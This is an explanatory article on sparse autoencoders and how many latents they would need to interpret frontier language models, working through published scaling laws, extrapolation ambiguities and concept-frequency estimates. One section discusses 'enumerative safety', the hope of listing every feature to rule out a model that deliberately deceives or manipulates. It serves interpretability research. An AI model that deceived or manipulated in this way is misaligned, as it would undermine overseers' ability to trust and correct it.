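# How large would sparse autoencoders have to be to interpret a frontier language model?

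## Sparse autoencoders and the aim of finding every concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. The researchers choose the number of parts before training starts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used up to 131,072 parts on a one-layer model built for research. Within a year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reached 34 million on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reached 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4. The Anthropic group still called its set incomplete. Estimates for a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) run to billions or even trillions of parts. They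 depend on how an SAE works, how its errors shrink as it grows, and the purpose for which it should be complete.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is typically thousands of numbers long. Later layers use these activations to predict the next token.

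Reading an activation one number at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions. An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, and under the linear representation hypothesis a model stores a feature as a direction in that space. How far the activation extends along the direction gives the feature's strength, and when two features are present at once, their contributions add. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen".

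A feature in this sense is something the model uses. It does not have to match a concept (something a person can name), but the method would be of little use if many features did not match one.

A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in tiny networks, using data they had generated themselves so that they knew the true features. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were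 usually absent, it stored more than two, but they interfered with one another, because a strong signal along one direction looks like a faint signal along its neighbours. Sparse features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere, which makes it easier to store many of them. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks, although it fits the finding that some neurons in those networks respond to several unrelated features.

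Because of superposition, the number of features in an activation isn't limited to its length. An activation of ten thousand numbers might hold ten thousand features or ten million. There is some reason to suspect the number is large, since language models contain information about rare things. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this includes information about people with only modest public presences, such as several members of their own team, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

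### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is meant to separate the features that a model packs together. Each of its units, called a latent, has its own direction, and the full set of learned directions is called the dictionary. Many papers also call these units "features", but the distinction matters for counting because a latent may correspond to nothing the model uses, and the SAE may lack latents for some of the model's features.

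In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has five latents, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon: (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The input activation is (1.9, 0.3).

1. The encoder gives each latent a score, by multiplying the activation's numbers by a set of weights and adding up. If the weights equal the directions, the five scores are 1.90, 0.87, −1.36, −1.71 and 0.30. Much of the 0.87 is interference from the neighbouring direction.
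2. A selection step keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. With k = 1, only the 1.90 survives.
3. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by its latent's direction and adds the results. Here that gives 1.90 × (1, 0) = (1.90, 0).
4. The training loss is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation, in this case 0² + 0.3² = 0.09.

Training repeats this on billions of activations, each time adjusting the weights and directions slightly to reduce the loss. Nobody supplies a list of concepts. Afterwards, people or another language model work out what a latent stands for by looking at the texts on which it activates. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the autoencoder computes z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and then x̂ = W_dec z + b, where x is the activation, z the scores that TopK keeps, x̂ the reconstruction, and b a learned offset. The loss is ‖x − x̂‖².

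The limit on k is the main reason an SAE's latents can be interpreted. There are infinitely many ways to write (1.9, 0.3) as a mixture of five directions, and most of them mean nothing. An SAE can settle on one only because it must use few latents at a time. Anthropic's SAEs of 2023 and 2024 had no fixed k. Instead, Anthropic set negative scores to zero and added a term to the loss that penalized the total size of the scores. The number of active latents therefore varied from token to token, and averaged under 300 in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

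Two numbers therefore describe an SAE's size. The width, n, is the total number of latents in the dictionary. The number of active latents, k (also written L0), is how many of them are used to reconstruct any one activation. Arguments about how large an SAE must be are nearly always about n.

Some of a dictionary's width can be wasted, because many latents stop activating during training. Both laboratories counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, the dead share rose with width, from roughly 2 percent of 1 million latents to 35 percent of 4 million and 65 percent of 34 million. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 percent at 16 million latents by initializing the encoder's weights as a copy of the decoder's directions and adding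 a loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining error. Their 16-million-latent dictionary therefore had about 15 million live latents, more than the roughly 12 million in the 34-million-latent dictionary.

The raw loss isn't comparable between models either, because their activations differ in scale. The usual fix is to divide the mean squared error by the error from always predicting the average activation, which gives the normalized error. If the average in the toy example is (0, 0), predicting it gives an error of 1.9² + 0.3² = 3.70, so the normalized error on this one activation is 0.09 / 3.70, or about 0.02. An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1.

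### Scaling laws and the price of a small exponent

A wider dictionary has a lower error, and the decline is regular enough that researchers fit curves to it. A common form is

y = a·x^(−b) + e

where y is the error and x is the width, or else the computing power spent on training. The constant e is the floor, the error that would remain, according to the fit, however large x became. The rest, a·x^(−b), is the removable error. The exponent b says how fast it falls (when x is the width, b is the width exponent). To halve the removable error one has to multiply x by 2^(1/b), so a small b is ruinous.

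| Exponent b | Growth in x that halves the removable error | Growth in x that cuts it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10^20 times |

Suppose an SAE with 1 million latents has a normalized error of 0.30, of which 0.10 is the floor, and suppose b is 0.1. Lowering the error to 0.20 takes about a billion latents, and lowering it to 0.15 takes about a trillion. Each step multiplies the width by about a thousand and lowers the error by half as much as the step before.

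The floor is a separate problem because it is hard to estimate from a short stretch of curve. With the same invented numbers, widening from 1 million to 10 million latents would lower the error from 0.30 to 0.259. A curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.064 passes through the same two points. The two curves still nearly agree at a billion latents, where the curve with a floor gives 0.20 and the one without gives 0.19. But the curve without a floor reaches an error of 0.10 at about 30 trillion latents, while the other never does. Extrapolating far beyond the data therefore relies heavily on a constant that the data may barely constrain. It is also unclear what a floor would consist of. Gao and colleagues were not sure beforehand that one should exist, but including it substantially improved their GPT-4 fits. They suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise that no dictionary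 compresses well.

Language model developers use scaling laws to plan large training runs from small ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) applied this method to dictionary learning, the family of techniques that includes SAEs. The team trained SAEs on the activations after the third layer of a four-layer model. Training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, so they varied both and looked for the combination with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The following month, Templeton and colleagues reported that for Claude 3 Sonnet, the loss under the best combination fell roughly as a power of compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

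These laws were designed to guide how to spend a given amount of compute, not to estimate how many features a model contains. Anthropic asked readers to treat the update like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. It also warned that the link between an SAE's loss and its usefulness is imperfect and might break down at sufficient scale, and forecasts of billions of latents involve that sort of scale.

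### Why anyone would want a complete dictionary

A partial dictionary is enough for many purposes. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave a strange answer can learn something from whichever latents are active. Completeness matters when the aim is to show that something is absent.

Elhage and colleagues set out this aim in 2022. They wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate. Behavioural testing can't justify that confidence because it covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. If researchers could list every feature, they could make statements about all of them, and so about dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Olah (2023) expressed the same hope in *Interpretability Dreams*. Machine learning research usually considers averages over a known distribution of inputs, whereas safety concerns the worst case on unfamiliar ones, and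 he thought a complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over". He called this a "vague, highly speculative idea" that would require solving both superposition and scalability. He also worried about how to use millions or billions of features, and hoped they would fall into families, as the entries of a large database do.

This plan later became known as "enumerative safety". *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique on LessWrong, credits the name to Neel Nanda and defines it as listing all of a model's features and inspecting them for dangerous capabilities or intentions. It calls the strategy "doomed from the start", mainly because individual features are not dangerous by themselves. For example, a feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous model or to one that is merely good at recognising guns. Similarly, situational awareness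 might consist of knowing the date, the place and the user's needs, all of which are harmless and useful.

Elhage and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that a model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour, so we shouldn't hope to find no "deception" feature. They meant instead to claim that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes its outputs. The list of features was meant as a starting point, with the connections still to be traced. The critique's answer is that moving from features to circuits only restates the plan. That seems too quick, since a claim about circuits does address the gun example. But moving to circuits makes the plan more demanding, because it requires both the complete list of features and an account of how they interact.

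More fundamentally, a complete list of concepts may not exist. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces the strategy of listing every feature to *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Interpretability Dreams*, and argues that it depends on a strong version of the idea that networks consist of features. The essay considers this strong version probably false. If part of a model's computation contains no features, a sparse autoencoder won't capture that part, however wide it is.

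Not everyone who worked on SAEs needed them to find every concept. Discussing disappointing SAE results in 2025, Sam Marks said that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs as a stepping stone to enumerative safety. He himself thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. If he is right, it is much less urgent to know how many latents an SAE needs for a frontier model.

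### Most concepts, or most of the performance

"Enough latents" can mean two things, and estimates that look like rivals are sometimes aiming at different ones.

One target for a sparse autoencoder is to have a latent for every concept the model knows. Researchers can measure its coverage by listing things the model knows, such as cities or chemical elements, and counting the share that have a dedicated latent. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need wider dictionaries. Gao and colleagues ran a related test with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, recording how well the single best latent predicted the answer to each. All such tests are limited because somebody has to write the list, which presumes knowing what kinds of features are natural.

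The other target is performance. Researchers replace the activations at one layer of the language model with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. A common score compares this damage with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros. By that score, one of Anthropic's SAEs on a four-layer model recovered 90 percent of the loss with about 33 active latents and a normalized error of 0.16. Another recovered 84 percent with about 9 active latents and an error of 0.25. These percentages make the SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing a whole layer damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. For this reason, Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much pretraining compute would produce a language model with the same loss as the impaired one.

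A dictionary could recover nearly all of a model's performance and still miss most of its concepts, because rare concepts barely affect average loss. Suppose a concept matters for one token in ten million, and a model without it has twice the loss on that token. Average loss over all text then rises by about one part in ten million, which is too little to notice. The missing concepts could include a rare one that a safety case depends on. A dictionary could also contain every concept people can list and still fail to recover the model's performance, if the model's predictions rely on structure in the activations that no one has named.

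Most of the fitted curves track reconstruction error, which measures neither target directly. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1, which could have a separate latent for every possible activation. Its reconstruction error would be zero, but its users would learn nothing from it.

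## Extrapolating reconstruction error from fitted curves

Gao and colleagues published enough coefficients to extend their GPT-4 error curves to a billion or a trillion latents with a few lines of arithmetic. The results can be read as estimates of how large a dictionary for a frontier model would have to be, but their reliability depends on how well a narrow range of data determines the curve and on whether reconstruction error is the right quantity to extrapolate.

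### Two laws for one layer of GPT-4

All the GPT-4 dictionaries in the study took their input from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, five-sixths of the way through the model. The team wanted a layer late enough to contain many features, but not so late that it specialises in predicting the next token. They used stretches of text only 64 tokens long, which they thought might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

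TopK selection makes different widths easy to compare, because k stays the same as the dictionary grows. It also avoids the error introduced by the older penalty on the total size of the scores, which shrinks every score towards zero. In a comparison at k = 128, the error fell faster with width under TopK than under the penalty. The exponent therefore depends partly on the training method, and a better method might steepen the curve further.

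The team fitted two laws. For the compute law, they looked for the lowest error that each amount of compute could buy, whether or not the dictionary had finished learning:

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

Here L is the normalized error, and C is the compute spent on the dictionary as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The joint law describes dictionaries that trained until their error stopped improving. It depends on both the width n and the number of active latents k:

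L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The six coefficients are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For any fixed k, the formula reduces to the familiar a·n^(−b) + e. At k = 32, where ln k is 3.47, the three parts are:

- the width exponent, b = 0.017 + 0.042 × 3.47 = 0.163
- the multiplier, a = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.47) = 1.49
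- the floor, e = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.47) = 0.199

With 16 million latents, n^(−0.163) is about 0.067, so the removable error is 1.49 × 0.067 = 0.10 and the total is 0.30. A larger k steepens the curve and lowers the floor. The law holds only while k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

| Width | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
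|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited (the floor) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Halving the removable error takes about 71 times the width at k = 32 and 23 times at k = 128. Under the compute law, it takes about 3,800 times the compute. If OpenAI had used as much compute to train this one dictionary as to pretrain GPT-4, the error would be about 0.15 under the compute law.

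These figures extrapolate far beyond the data. The joint law is based on dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, so a billion latents is 10,000 times the widest of them and a trillion is 10 million times. Even the 16-million row in the table is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues left their dictionary of that width out of the series. They trained it on 40 billion tokens but lacked the compute to reach convergence. The compute law is based on runs that used between about a billionth and a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the smallest of those runs were off the trend.

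The compute law also has a lower floor, at 0.09, than the joint law, whose floor is 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.16 at k = 512, the largest k that the team plotted. For the same k, the compute law's floor should be at least as high as the joint law's, because a dictionary that stops training early shouldn't end up with a lower error than one of the same width that trains to the end. Since it is much lower, at least one of the two floors is an artefact of the fitting. The compute law falls below 0.20 at about 0.04 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute, but the joint law at k = 32 never does.

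Wider dictionaries also need more training. For GPT-4, the number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so ten times the width took about 4.5 times the tokens. The team pointed out that this sublinear growth can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens each latent learns from would shrink towards zero.

GPT-4 is no longer a frontier model, and the study suggests that larger models are harder to reconstruct. The team compared models in the GPT-4 family, from about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute up to GPT-4 itself, with k held at 32. The larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. The exponent was about 0.26 for the much smaller GPT-2 small, against 0.163 from the joint law for GPT-4. If the trend has continued, the table above is too optimistic for a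 2026 model, though the team published no formula for estimating by how much.

### How much of GPT-4 the largest dictionary preserved

A normalized error gives little sense of what a dictionary has missed. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the effect in pretraining compute. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions, the model performed like one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

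The same dictionary scores 98.2 percent on the older "loss recovered" metric, which uses a zeroed layer as its baseline. An example with invented numbers shows how both scores can be correct. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, zeroing the layer raises it to 10.0, and substituting the dictionary's reconstructions raises it to 2.144. The dictionary then avoids 7.856 of the 8.0 increase in loss, or 98.2 percent. But a large language model's loss falls so slowly with pretraining compute that a tenfold increase in compute might lower it by only 0.144, the same amount that the reconstructions add.

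The 10 percent figure is easier to interpret, and it makes the dictionary look much worse. It doesn't mean that the dictionary contains 10 percent of GPT-4's concepts. It also comes from a substitution at only one layer, and a full account of the model would need dictionaries at many layers, each with its own errors.

When k was fixed and only the width varied, the extra loss followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error. This might make it possible to forecast performance from width, but the clean relationship comes from GPT-2 small. The team was less confident in the corresponding GPT-4 runs, although the results were consistent.

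### The "billions or trillions" remark

The best-known estimate comes from *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the OpenAI blog post that announced the study. It lists among the limitations that fully mapping the concepts in frontier models may require "billions or trillions of features". The post gives no calculation for this estimate, which directly follows the sentence about losing the equivalent of ten times the compute.

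Someone who used the joint law's curves to estimate how many latents it would take to eliminate most of the removable error would naturally say "billions or trillions". Starting from 16 million latents, halving that error takes about 1.1 billion latents at k = 32 and about 370 million at k = 128. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 23 trillion at k = 32 and about 540 billion at k = 128.

But OpenAI's remark was about mapping concepts, and neither law measures how many concepts an autoencoder captures. No one has shown that a removable error of, say, 0.02 means important concepts are missing. The performance result supports the claim that 16 million latents are too few, or at least that these 16 million were too few after incomplete training. It doesn't show how many would be enough. The remark seems best taken as an informed guess, which is how OpenAI worded it.

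### A forecast of saturation on Llama

A more recent scaling law points to a very different answer. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Storing activations for training can take terabytes, so they wanted to know how many distinct activations a dictionary needs if it is trained on each one more than once.

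They used four widths (16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 latents), three training budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations) and eight sizes of stored set for each combination. At the largest budget, for instance, the stored set ranged from 10 million activations, which the SAE saw 128 times each, to 1.28 billion that it saw once. An average of 32 latents were active throughout. The score was explained variance, which is one minus the normalized error. The fitted law is

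explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 · D^(−0.486) − 0.440 · N^(−0.477)

where D is the width and N is the effective number of activations, which counts repeats at a discount. The discount is steeper for wide dictionaries. At 128,000 latents, 160 million activations shown eight times each count as about 910 million fresh ones.

The paper doesn't give units for the coefficients, but the law comes close to the observed scores if D is in thousands of latents and N in millions of activations. Its errors then also have the sizes that Koriagin and colleagues report. If D were the plain number of latents, the width term would be about 0.003 at 16,000 latents, and widening the dictionary could hardly improve reconstruction. But in the actual runs at the largest budget, going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents raised the best explained variance from 0.653 to 0.720.

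In those units, the law implies that dictionaries improve little beyond a fairly small size. With unlimited data, a dictionary of about 1.3 million latents would come within 0.01 of the ceiling. Under GPT-4's joint law at the same k, a dictionary would need about 24 trillion latents to get equally close to that law's floor.

| | GPT-4, joint law | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 32 | 32 on average |
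| Widths behind the fit | roughly 10,000 to 100,000 | 16,000 to 128,000 |
| Width exponent | 0.163 | 0.486 |
| Floor of the normalized error | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Growth in width that halves the removable error | 71 times | 4.2 times |
| Width that leaves 0.01 of removable error | about 24 trillion | about 1.3 million |

Part of the contrast may be real, because Llama-3.1 8B is far smaller than GPT-4 and smaller models are easier to reconstruct. Koriagin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, where dictionaries of 32,000 latents explained 0.796 of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.743 in the 8-billion-parameter one. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the exponent for Llama is also much higher than the 0.26 that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-2 small, which is even smaller than Llama.

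The ceiling also applies only to descriptions that use about 32 latents at a time. In a side experiment, a dictionary with just 32,000 latents, about 100 of them active, explained 0.763 of the variance. This is above 0.760, the law's limit for a dictionary of any width with 32 active latents. The dictionary also used a different selection rule, but the larger number of active latents probably accounts for most of the gain.

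The data requirement is the more solid result. At the largest budget, the score levelled off at between 20 and 40 million distinct activations for 16,000 latents, and the range doubled with every doubling of width, up to 160 to 320 million for 128,000, or 1,250 to 2,500 per latent. If the proportion held, a billion latents would need between one and three trillion distinct activations. One would also expect linear growth from Gao and colleagues' argument that n^0.65 can't last. But a dictionary with enough distinct data may still need more training. The 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary had 2,500 tokens per latent and still hadn't converged.

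Koriagin and colleagues fitted the law to the three narrower widths and used it to predict the results for 128,000 latents, twice the widest dictionary in the fit. This is the only test of the width exponent. The fit predicted the results well at the largest budget, and less well at the smaller budgets, where the 128,000-latent dictionary was undertrained. The levelling-off with more data also appeared at two other layers, in the Qwen3 models, and on mathematical text and Python code, but those checks all used a single width, so they can't show whether the width exponent holds in those settings.

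### How the exponent and the floor trade off

Many different curves can fit scores from only four widths. The best scores at the largest budget were 0.6530, 0.6810, 0.7030 and 0.7197. Each doubling of width helped less than the one before, which could mean that a ceiling is near, or that the curve has a small exponent and will keep rising slowly far beyond the widths tested.

Both readings fit the four scores. A curve with the published exponent of 0.486 and a ceiling of 0.757 passes within 0.0016 of all four, and so does a curve with a ceiling of 0.869 and an exponent of 0.18, the value GPT-4's joint law gives at k = 50. The published law, which was fitted to all 96 runs at once, misses these scores by up to 0.007. The curve with the high exponent comes within 0.01 of its ceiling at about 2 million latents, while the curve with the low exponent needs about 400 billion.

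The curve that fits the four scores best lies in between, with an exponent of 0.37 and a ceiling of 0.777, and it needs about 15 million latents to come within 0.01 of that ceiling. It matches the scores almost perfectly, but a curve with three adjustable numbers will nearly always come close to four points. Koriagin and colleagues ran each configuration once, so it is hard to know whether a miss of 0.0016 is evidence against a curve or just ordinary variation between runs.

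The published exponent may also be too high. When the SAE sees only fresh activations, the law's data term doesn't depend on width, so doubling the budget from 640 million to 1.28 billion should raise the score by about 0.006 at every width. In the runs, the best score rose by 0.0008 at 16,000 latents and by 0.0087 at 128,000. The widest dictionaries were evidently still undertrained, which lowers their scores in a way that looks like an approaching ceiling. The gain from the last doubling of width was 0.008 at the smallest budget, 0.012 at the middle one and 0.017 at the largest, and it might grow further with more training.

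One well-trained dictionary with a million latents would largely settle which curve fits this layer better. At that width, the high-exponent curve predicts an explained variance of 0.743, and the low-exponent curve predicts 0.767.

GPT-4's joint law has the same weakness. The table below compares the law at k = 32 with two other curves that give the same errors at 10,000 and 100,000 latents. Between those widths, both curves stay within about 0.002 of the published law.

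| Curve | Exponent | Error at 100,000 | At 16 million | At 1 billion | At 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published law, floor 0.20 | 0.163 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Floor 0.09, as in the compute law | 0.117 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| No floor | 0.095 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Reaching an error of 0.18 would take about a billion latents on the curve with no floor, while no number of latents is enough under the published law. Adding the floor improved Gao and colleagues' fits, and they fitted several values of k together, which constrains the curve more than a single value would. But a better fit within the data doesn't establish where the floor is, as their two laws show. The 16-million-latent dictionary could have helped decide between the curves if it had converged.

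The curves that developers use to plan the training of language models have the same problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the equally good curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. In a synthetic example, the estimates from two curves still differed by a factor of about 75, though both curves had fitting losses within 1 percent of the best possible. The GPT-4 forecasts extrapolate much further than 300 times beyond the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that an error in the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates, and that having to estimate the floor adds uncertainty that is tied to the slope.

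SAE studies often cover a narrow range of widths. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with widths from 3,072 to 12,288 on embeddings of scientific abstracts. They fitted power laws without a floor and found exponents of 0.12 to 0.18. For their computer-science results at k = 16, an exponent of 0.13 with no floor fits about as well as an exponent of 0.26 with a floor of 0.10. At a billion latents, the first curve gives an error of about 0.04 and the second about 0.10. Abstracts in one field don't require a billion latents, but the fits to language models have the same ambiguity.

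Estimating a floor requires dictionaries of at least three widths. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to 844 public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, but only six of the 68 layers had enough widths, so they assumed no floor in their main analysis. They warned that this assumption understates the exponent wherever a real floor exists. The exponents also varied from layer to layer, so we couldn't use even a perfect fit for one layer of GPT-4 to determine the widths that the other layers need.

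More careful tuning would help somewhat. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that poor tuning can completely hide a scaling law in small language models. They couldn't fit a reliable law with 4 or 16 training configurations at each size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Gao and colleagues described their individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they had tried only a coarse set of learning rates. But Lourie and colleagues also found that extrapolation compounds small errors even with good tuning.

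### Doubts about error as the target

Even if someone trained a dozen dictionaries with up to a billion latents and established the curve beyond doubt, it would still describe only reconstruction error. People train SAEs to get the latents, and reconstruction is a means of finding them. Gao and colleagues therefore called the approach behind their compute law, which seeks the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. That goal is sensible for a language model, because its developers care about its predictions.

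They also noted that comparing errors across widths isn't fair, because a wider dictionary has a looser bottleneck. Picking 32 latents out of 100,000 conveys about 410 bits, not counting the scores, while picking 32 out of a billion conveys about 840. The extra bits can describe each activation more closely even if the additional latents correspond to nothing in the model. For example, when the team trained SAEs on random vectors of 768 numbers, which contain no features, the error still fell as the dictionaries grew, though only with an exponent of 0.04.

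Lower reconstruction error doesn't always mean less damage to the model. In GPT-2 small, the normalized error drops at the last two layers, but substituting the reconstructions there harms the model's predictions more than at earlier layers. In the 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary, latents that matched the team's list of test concepts began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens of training.

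Reconstruction error is still useful. On GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally did better on the team's other measures too, including the tests for known concepts and the search for simple explanations of what a latent responds to. For GPT-4, however, a large share of randomly sampled activations didn't yet fit a single clear meaning. The team thought that better techniques, more latents and more training tokens might overcome this.

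Koriagin and colleagues found a similar separation when they varied the amount of distinct data. More distinct data steadily improved reconstruction up to the plateau, but hardly changed how well individual latents predicted labelled concepts. It also did not fix feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific latent activates instead. Absorption got worse at two of the three widths they tested.

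## Estimating the number of latents from how often concepts occur

We can also estimate the necessary width from how often concepts occur, instead of from errors. Templeton and colleagues checked whether their three dictionaries had latents for concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet had learned, and compared the results with how often each concept occurs in text. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the relation was regular enough to extrapolate. A dictionary should need about a billion latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

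### How the team decided that a concept had a latent

To test a concept, the team gave the model a short prompt that ended with it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any of the explanations identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "especially" Feynman just barely counted, but one that mentioned them "such as" Feynman did not.

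This procedure misses a latent that ranks sixth on the chosen prompt, and it counts a concept as found even if the latent covers only part of it.

A hit is also weak evidence that the latent responds reliably elsewhere. In July 2024, Anthropic published a check on latents that seemed to stand for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched 160,000 short passages for ones highly relevant to each topic, and the matching latent stayed inactive on most of the passages it found. Other latents often activated instead. One, for example, tended to activate near the word "brain", where the brain-science latent often did not. So when the concept study counts a concept as present, we know only that some latent responds to it in one simple sentence.

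Even by this standard, the dictionaries had obvious gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents in the 34-million-latent dictionary for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

To find out why some concepts had a latent and others did not, they tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose both common and rare concepts, all with one-word names that have few other meanings. Then they counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements whose names appeared often almost always had a latent, and those whose names appeared rarely did not.

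### One over the number of live latents

In each dictionary, the chance that a concept had a latent rose with its frequency, along a curve that looks like a stretched S when frequency is on a logarithmic scale. The curves for wider dictionaries lay further towards the rare end. But when the team rescaled frequency by the number of live latents in each dictionary, the three curves nearly coincided. If f is a concept's frequency per token and n_live is the number of live latents, the concept has even odds of a latent when

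f × n_live ≈ 1

More exactly, the crossing point was slightly below 1 in all three dictionaries, and it was roughly the same for all four categories.

| Latents in total | Dead share | Live latents | Frequency at which a concept has about even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

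For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the rule gives about a billion live latents. That extrapolates about 85 times beyond the largest dictionary in the study, which is a small extrapolation compared with those of the GPT-4 error curves. A dictionary of that width would still miss half the concepts at that frequency, so capturing nearly all of them would require a wider one.

The rule's answer also depends on the rarest concept the user cares about, because the rule converts a concept's frequency into a width. For concepts that occur once in a trillion tokens, it gives a trillion latents. The rule therefore can't be used to estimate how many concepts a model contains.

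Dead latents raise the required total further. If 7 percent of latents die, as in the largest GPT-4 dictionary, a dictionary needs about 1.1 billion latents to have a billion live ones. If 65 percent die, it needs 2.9 billion. In the three Claude dictionaries, however, the number of live latents grew only as about the 0.7 power of the total. If that trend continued, a dictionary with a billion live latents would need about 19 billion in total, and 95 percent of them would be dead. Three dictionaries are weak evidence for such a trend, and the GPT-4 result suggests that better training can prevent most dead latents.

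Dead latents are also hard to tell from rare ones. A latent that activates once in a billion tokens has only a 1 percent chance of activating in the 10-million-token sample that the team used to identify dead latents, so this test would count as dead nearly all the latents that the rule is meant to provide. The problem may already affect the 34-million-latent dictionary. A latent that activated once in 12 million tokens would have had a 43 percent chance of staying inactive in the sample. Some of the 65 percent of latents counted as dead may therefore work on rare text, in which case the dictionary had more than 12 million useful latents and the constant in the rule is somewhat inaccurate.

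### A billion concepts under Zipf's law

Templeton and colleagues speculated that their rule is connected to Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the nth most frequent item in a collection occurs about 1/n as often as the most frequent one. Under this law, the millionth most frequent concept is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If a dictionary covers concepts in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent, then one with ten times as many latents will include concepts that are ten times rarer, as the team observed.

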